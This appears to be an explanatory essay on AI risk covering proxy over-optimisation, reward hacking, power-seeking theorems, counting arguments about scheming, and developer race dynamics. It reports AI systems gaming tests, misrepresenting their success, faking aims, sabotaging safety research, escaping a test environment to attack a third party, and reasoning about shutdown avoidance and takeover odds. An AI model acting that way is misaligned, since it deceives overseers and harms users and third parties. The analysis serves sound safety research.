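A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of the spreadsheet example. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the score needed for selection eventually brings the expected true value of those selected back down to the average of all candidates. Suppose true value still follows the bell curve, but the chance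 of an error larger than *x* falls only as 1/*x*³. Candidates who score above 10 are then worth about 0.3 on average, and those who score above 100 are worth about 0.03. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this pattern a "strong" Goodhart's law, because among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value.

In the "catastrophic Goodhart" model, the winner is only as good as a candidate picked at random, so the effort of selection is wasted. That would ruin the fund's investment strategy, but it would be a disaster only if randomly picked candidates were dangerous, so the name can mislead. Optimising leaves people worse off than not optimising only if the errors are related to the true value or the optimisation uses up something people need.

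Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true value are related in practice. For example, suppose judges assess excellent and terrible candidates perfectly but make large mistakes about middling ones. The highest scores will then go to middling candidates whom the judges overrate, and selecting more strictly will stop helping even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

Some proxies are safe to optimise very hard. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can get its reward from a proof checker, which verifies every step. Apart from bugs in the checker, the main problem is that the formal statement may not express what the mathematician meant. Developers have no comparable check for honesty or for a good society.

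### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which optimising a proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. A human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot is given a fixed goal that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world until it scores as high on its goal as the resources allow.

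Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their total utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for ad revenue and engagement quality. The numbers below show one possible path that starts with high diversity and well-being.

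| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the proxy rises, the designers gain at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce. After the best point, they lose as the proxy keeps rising, and they eventually end up worse off than when they began.

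The neglected attributes end at their minimum because the robot can keep raising the proxy by reducing them. If any diversity is left, reducing it a little frees up attention for ads, which raises the proxy, so the robot hasn't finished. The robot needs no hostility to diversity to do this, since it gains nothing by keeping any.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however low. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for instance, if each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost as it increases, and the benefits and costs of different attributes add up. The second is that some neglected attribute can fall low enough. In the table,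 diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the total only drops to 14.1. Applying the theorem to human extinction also requires assuming that the goal leaves out something people need to survive, and that the system is able to use it up.

The theorem also assumes that keeping any neglected attribute always takes resources, but real goods often support one another. A delivery company that aims only to deliver parcels still needs drivers who are well enough to drive, so it has a reason to protect their health up to a point. Optimising a proxy can therefore do little harm in such cases, but the company would lose its reason to protect drivers if it switched to self-driving vans.

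A slightly wrong goal can cause a large loss. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward for reaching its true goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers also give it a twentieth of that reward for each moment it spends at a useful intermediate step, it earns the most by staying there forever. Similarly, a builder would be tempted to leave a bridge nearly finished if that paid £5,000 a week and completing it paid £100,000, followed by years without work.

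Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave every neglected attribute as it found it, so any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But it would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people could keep updating the goal, rewarding whichever attributes matter most at the time, letting the robot work briefly, then choosing again. In the table, they would stop at the best point.

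The second remedy guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them revise its goal. Companies revise the goals they give AI systems all the time, so the theorem, which assumes a fixed goal, describes current practice poorly. It would fit better if people lost the ability to revise those goals.

### Over-optimisation in language models

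In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation on language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a second system called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgement.

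Checking this proxy against real people would have taken a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the system) as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against these smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold model's scores.

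They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The predicted gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

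The bell-curve model can't explain the fall, because more selection always helps when errors follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers which exploit the reward model's mistakes tend to be worse in other ways too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that have no separate reward model.

In the 2022 experiments, better feedback from larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. Later researchers reduced the damage by combining several reward models or by treating scores pessimistically, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). But the gold standard was itself only a model of human preferences, so the experiments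 couldn't reveal mistakes that it shared with the smaller reward models.

Developers could respond by stopping optimisation at the peak, but only if they can find it. Gao and colleagues could find it because they had the gold score. Ordinary developers have to ask people for fresh judgements, which works only while people can still tell good answers from bad ones.

Another common precaution is to penalise the chatbot for departing from a trusted earlier version. Developers usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two versions give every answer with the same probability and grows as those probabilities move further apart. (The distance *d* above is its square root.) In the 2022 experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

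Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy score is heavy-tailed. A chatbot can behave normally almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with an enormous mistaken score. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* falls as 1/*x*³. If the chatbot gives an answer scoring above a million once in every 100,000 tries, its average score rises by at least 10 or so, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, so the penalty hardly discourages the change. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50, which the penalty would easily prevent.

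Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Outputting the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average score. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the reward, but capping creates its own errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming a huge one.

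### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, as the racing boat did when it circled for points. AI agents that write software have many chances to do this. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests can sometimes edit the tests.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, reported that learning to cheat in training can lead to worse behaviour. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but the problems persisted when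 it worked as an agent.

The same researchers found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Presumably the model was then less likely to learn that it was a system that breaks rules. So a flaw in a proxy can affect a system's behaviour well beyond the task, but how developers present the task can matter as much as the flaw.

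The safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios, and the company ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a clear boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

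| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, at least of the kinds that Gray Swan tests for. The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest. Reinforcement learning is standard across the industry, so the rates should be much closer together if training on imperfect rewards made frequent cheating unavoidable. Models from the same company also differ greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The estimates are imprecise (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the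 best few models means little, but imprecision can't explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

Other tests are less encouraging. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as the tracker's best performer, to play chess in a test of its own ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that stressed the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore come from vague instructions, which are easy to fix once someone notices them. However, the model never disclosed in its final answers that it had used the engine.

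Clearer instructions don't always stop a model from cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity problems, and all but one cheated without special instructions. Strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test.

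That shift is a reason to be careful with low scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A cheating rate is also a proxy. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a developer who optimised hard for a low score could still end up with a model that cheats in ways the test doesn't cover.

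Some gap between proxy and goal seems inherent in most training, but how often systems exploit that gap does not seem fixed. Much less is known about whether developers can keep the rate low as optimisation gets stronger. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are among those that cheat least, which is evidence against the simple rule that better models cheat more. It is weaker evidence about how systems would behave if they were better than their testers at finding loopholes.

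### From a loss of value to a catastrophe

The harm measured so far is mostly small. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by deleting a test it couldn't convert and then saying it had converted the tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 users' reports of misbehaving agents, only some of which involve reward hacking. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the true share of severe cases may be lower.

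In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked a third party because they were pursuing a test score. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The attack never put civilisation at risk, and Hugging Face disclosed it the same month.

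To get from incidents like these to an existential catastrophe, one needs further premises about scale, irreversibility and correction.

The system has to control enough of what people depend on. A coding agent that deletes a test can spoil one project, but a system that allocated a country's energy or farmland could do far more damage with the same kind of mistake. Copying can also increase the scale of the damage, because millions of copies of one model that share a flaw may all fail in the same way at about the same time, so the failures won't average out. The Decoder, a news site, reported a warning from AISI that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant. A model that cheated a tenth as often but did a hundred times as much damage each time would do ten times as much harm overall.

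The damage also has to be permanent. In the recommendation example, the designers could restore diversity by changing the ranking, and nothing in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model prevents them from recovering what they lost. People can't undo a death, and they may be unable to restore a destroyed ecosystem. But humanity easily survives common, small irreversible losses, such as deleted data with no backup. An existential catastrophe requires the loss of something that everyone needs and nobody can replace, or a permanent loss of control.

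Finally, correction has to fail. People correct a bad proxy if they notice the problem, want to fix it and still can. They may not notice if they judge the system by the measure it optimises. They may not want to fix it if the proxy is profitable, which is a familiar failing of organisations. And they may be unable to fix it if the system changes things faster than they can respond or works to stop them. Goodhart's law alone gives no reason to expect such resistance, but a system that pursued a fixed proxy and understood its situation might have a reason to resist, because it would usually score higher if nobody changed the proxy or switched the system off.

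## Why many goals might lead to seeking power

A robot can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this example to explain why a machine might protect itself without a survival instinct. A robot with the goal of curing cancer or sorting parcels would have the same reason to stay switched on.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would want some of the same things, and in 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help with something else. For a robot whose final goal is to fetch coffee, survival is an instrumental goal. Other common ones are resources, information and better reasoning. An agent also has a reason to protect its final goals. If it wants as many paperclips as possible,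 it has a reason to stop people from making it want fewer, since that would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

Most of these instrumental goals are forms of power, in the broad sense of being able to influence what happens. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If so, people can't count on a very intelligent AI to work out for itself that it should leave them in charge.

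### Useful power and catastrophic power

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines two claims: that some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims and adds a much stronger one, that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

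An argument for existential risk needs this strong version. The weak version, that power is useful for many goals, is hard to deny but doesn't establish existential risk by itself. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

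These comparisons are reassuring only if AI systems have a similar competing concern. A system that gave no weight to people would have only the risk of failure to weigh against the benefits of power. The disagreement is therefore largely about which goals AI systems will have, although the thesis became popular partly because it seemed not to require knowing them.

### The power-seeking theorems in a small example

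Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first leads to a single end state, such as being switched off. The second leads to a junction, from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches, and it cares only about the long run.

Since we don't know what this agent wants, we can draw a reward for each of the four end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each end state then has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of them lie past the junction, so the chance that the agent should go there is 3/4. With 99 end states past the junction, it would be 99%. The agent avoids shutdown because another end state usually has a higher reward, not because it fears shutdown or desires power.

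*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind. It defines the power of a state as roughly the best result the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

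Their theorems don't depend on one particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward lies past the junction. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of the reshufflings of each reward function. The main condition is that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. A short-sighted agent can behave differently. One that cared only about its next step would compare the shutdown state with the junction itself, and would be equally likely to favour either.

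These results apply to agents that always act optimally, which real ones don't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as changing the settings of its decision procedure can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. One of the paper's examples is a procedure for the video game Pac-Man that takes a number from 1 to 6, walks into a ghost if the number is 1, and survives otherwise. It doesn't optimise anything, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. The result wouldn't apply to a procedure that walked into the ghost under every setting, because changing the setting couldn't redirect it.

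Better training methods may make it easier to redirect an agent by changing its rewards. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could make it fetch treasure from another room. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch whatever earns the most reward. Developers want methods that can train a system for many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli suspect that such methods, once good enough, will tend to produce power-seeking agents. In 2022 they thought agents trained by reinforcement learning were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to resist shutdown. That is now less reassuring, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of their test environment.

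### How training changes the odds

The 3/4 probability comes from treating all four end states alike, but developers don't choose rewards at random. The table shows how this probability changes if training influences the agent's goals. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and any reward that training doesn't fix is drawn uniformly from that range.

| What training does | Chance that the best end state lies past the junction |
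|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Sets the reward for shutdown at 0.9 | 27% |
| Sets the reward for shutdown at 0.9, with 100 end states past the junction | More than 99.9% |
| Makes the agent value the three states past the junction equally | 50% |
| Makes shutdown the best outcome | 0% |

When an agent has few alternatives, a high reward for shutdown is enough to make it shut down. With 100 alternatives, at least one will almost certainly score above 0.9, so the agent will shut down only if it prefers that to everything else it could reach. Developers could reasonably aim for that preference, at least when someone has asked the system to shut down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some reshufflings are more likely than others, but they add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

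Another difficulty is that training covers only some situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Many reward functions would fit everything that happened in training but assign different rewards in the new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent could keep visiting would not change any reward it received in training.

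In their model, the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the reward in the other state repeatedly. Suppose each reward is worth 1 and the agent values every later step at 99% of the one before. Shutdown is then worth 1 in total, and staying in the other state is worth 100. So most of the reward functions that fit the training data may still favour avoiding shutdown. But this is again a count of possibilities. It shows that training hasn't logically ruled out a bad result, not that one is likely. Developers can also add shutdown requests to the training data, so that such requests are no longer entirely new to the agent.

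*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that training may also reinforce power-seeking, because gaining power often leads to results that developers reward. It cites an experiment in which the language models that took the most power-seeking actions were those fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward. Punishing such actions might teach a system to take them only when nobody is watching. This argument is more persuasive than the one based on counting reward functions, because it gives a reason why training would favour power-seeking.

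### What the theorems leave out

Turner initially read the theorems too strongly, as the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a correction Turner posted under the name TurnTrout (2019), gives the example of a person choosing between college and trade school. College leads to a choice of two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go to college afterwards, so it keeps all three open. If every ranking of the careers is equally likely, the best career requires college two-thirds of the time, and in those cases the person should go there directly.

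Trade school gives more power in Turner's sense, but for most goals it is a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a choice with this structure in which the more powerful option has a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for the other, yet is the best choice only one-third of the time. An AI could likewise ignore a chance to gain power that its task didn't require. For example, a system that has to translate a document by noon would gain little by taking over a data centre first.

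The theorems also show little about choices the agent can undo. If it can move freely back and forth between two states, and it values reward at each step at 99% of the same reward one step earlier, its power in the two states differs by at most 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The theorems apply much better to irreversible choices such as permanent shutdown.

The largest gap is between power in Turner's sense and power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet understand when such agents would disempower anyone else, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner has since criticised arguments that predict an AI's behaviour by counting possibilities, and he includes both papers in that criticism.

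### Tarsney and Gallow on agents with random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how much of the thesis is true without Turner's assumptions about rewards. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its goal is random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. It chooses whatever gives the best result on average.

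One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other allows and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

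Real choices rarely work like this, since gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. With the first, an agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first power, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

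Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Predicting their choices requires knowing something about their goals. The claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal therefore contains some truth but may often be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power would be nearly as useful to it. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of getting such power than about systems that face many rivals of similar strength.

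Even then, an agent may do better by not seeking power. Suppose it rates the future it expects from cooperating with people at 0.6, where 1 is the best possible outcome and 0 is what follows a failed takeover. If it rates absolute power at 1, it should attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success is above 60%. An agent that rated cooperation at 0.95 would need a chance of success above 95%. So people could reduce the danger by making takeovers likely to fail or by making cooperation worth more to the AI, even if they couldn't remove its interest in power. Neither method would help much against a system that was almost sure to succeed and expected to gain a lot.

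Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that gains power must take it from others. If friends ordering pizza are all so polite that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is how most people who worry about AI picture conflict with AI.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts with random desires but is more sceptical. Gallow finds that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their present desires, as Bostrom expected. They would also tend to keep their options open, but getting rid of humans can close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow admitted to having no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision.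 *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes one of the tendencies, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

One objection to Gallow's approach is that comparing individual plans can hide what they have in common. In the example with four end states, each of the four complete plans is equally likely to be the best, but three of them begin by going to the junction. Similarly, an AI's best plan might be impossible to guess but still very likely to begin with acquiring money or computers. Gallow asked critics who disliked the way the paper spreads probability over desires to suggest a better way. That is a fair request, and the most promising response is to stop treating desires as random. Companies build agents to complete long tasks in the outside world, and resources are useful for many such tasks.

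### Thorstad's case against the strong version

Thorstad examines an informal defence of the strong version as well as the theorems. This defence claims that people will deploy many misaligned agents, whose goals differ from what people want, and that such agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that the two claims use different standards of misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't enslave anyone. The second claim holds only if a system cares far too little about human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that its concern for people makes little difference.

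The usual evidence that goals can go that far wrong comes from very simple systems. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake. Language models understand much more. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

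This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as people assumed in older thought experiments, but weaker evidence about what the models would do. Anthropic's reward-hacking model, for example, behaved well in conversation but not as an agent. A system can also know what people would find wrong without giving it much weight. But Thorstad is asking for a reason to expect extreme misalignment, so he doesn't have to show that AI will be safe. The failures that researchers have observed so far are mostly much milder than that.

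Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, not that they will try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would matter a great deal if the agents already had that goal, but it is compatible with almost any aim. An agent that wanted to save whales would also prefer to stay switched on. The best reply is that people may keep trying to switch off a system they distrust, so the system could be sure of staying on only by taking away their ability to switch it off. That is plausible for a capable agent in an open conflict with people, though it assumes that the agent cares more about its task than about obeying them.

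The second objection concerns how the theorems count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the earlier example, engineers could replace shutdown with ten states, each with the agent counting sheep in a different way. If all the rewards are still independent, the best end state has a 10/13 (77%) chance of being in Dreamland, and the chance that it lies past the junction falls from 75% to 23%.

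If the theorems describe real agents, this trick would be an easy way to make AI safe. It is much more likely that the trick wouldn't work, because a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want. Someone defending the thesis can reply that an agent with a goal in the outside world, such as curing a disease, would treat all of Dreamland as one useless outcome and still care about the differences between states outside it. This reply saves a version of the argument by assuming something about the agent's goals, and Thorstad and Gallow both stress that the argument needs such assumptions.

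Thorstad's last objection is that we can infer little about an agent with particular values from facts about reshuffled values. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the first at 1 and the second at −100, and it isn't mere luck that these values aren't reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reshufflings that favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

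Krakovna and Kramar give the best reply. They consider only swaps that leave everything the agent experienced in training unchanged. Thorstad learned many lessons growing up that apply to old ladies, whereas an AI may have had no training for a situation in which it could take control. How worrying this is depends on how well its training carries over to such a situation, and we can't learn that from the theorems or the example of the old lady.

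### Counting possible goals

Many people argue more directly that an AI will probably have bad goals because most possible goals are bad. Such counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Carlsmith discusses a version about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do so. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

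Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would have made machine learning look impossible. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of them fail on other problems. Such networks learn to add, whereas a counting argument would predict that they memorise the examples and fail elsewhere. Ordinary training avoids the bad solutions, although other researchers have shown that they exist by deliberately training networks that get nearly everything right in training and do no better than chance on new data.

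Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the four-state example, someone who counted end states would give shutdown a chance of 1/4, and someone who counted the agent's first actions would give it 1/2. The problem isn't limited to small examples. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

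- 1/3, if one picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle's edge
- 1/2, if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle
- 1/4, if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle

All three methods seem reasonable, and the question has no right answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. For AI, the training process corresponds to how the line is drawn.

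Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with anything. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, so they look for an AI's goals in the behaviour it learned from its training data. This position is more controversial, and Belrose later explained that it was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference.

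Defenders of counting reply that they never meant to treat all functions as equally likely. They propose counting the settings of a network's parameters instead. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones, which helps to explain why networks learn to add and so answers the parody about addition. The defenders expect most of the goals favoured by this count to be bad too, because what people want is complicated and the simplest goals are unrelated to it. However, nobody understands the parameters of large networks well enough to do the count, so the conclusion that bad goals would dominate remains a guess.

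Another reply is that people can check whether a network has learned addition more easily than whether it is scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples gives wrong answers on new ones, and its developers notice. A schemer would give the right answers on purpose. The success of machine learning therefore shows that networks generalise well on tasks people can test, which is only indirect evidence about a system that is trying to pass the tests.

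Experiments with simpler systems give some reason for optimism. In one video game, an agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, even though many other strange rules would also have fitted the new data. But the developers knew what to change because they had noticed that going right and getting the coin were different goals, and a wrong goal is harder to correct when nobody has thought of it.

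Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments can't justify a figure that low, because refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it is almost impossible. They also offer some direct evidence against scheming, such as the tendency of networks to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But 0.1% still looks overconfident, because Anthropic's reward-hacking model began to fake its aims without being rewarded for it, although that experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

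*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a more moderate position. When a commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting, the author conceded that such arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train AI. The author also compared AI systems with animals. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but mice have legs because natural selection favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it would be to create a training process that favours leaving humans alive as reliably as natural selection favoured legs in mice.

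## Competition between developers and between states

A safe way to train AI protects people only if developers use it, and using it may slow them down relative to rivals who don't. Several heads of AI companies have warned that AI could destroy humanity, yet their companies keep building it quickly. Each of these leaders may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have a good reason not to slow down alone.

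### Two ways into a race that nobody wants

Suppose two developers can each be careful or hurry. The table shows what each result is worth to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Hurry | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If hurrying past a careful rival is worth 5, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying is better for a developer whatever its rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful and 2 instead of 0 if the rival hurries. Both therefore hurry and get 2, although both would get 4 if they were careful. Promises don't help much, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

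If hurrying past a careful rival is worth only 3, the developers are in what game theorists call an assurance game. A developer that trusts its rival to be careful now does best by being careful too, and hurries only if it fears that the rival will. With these numbers, it should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be.

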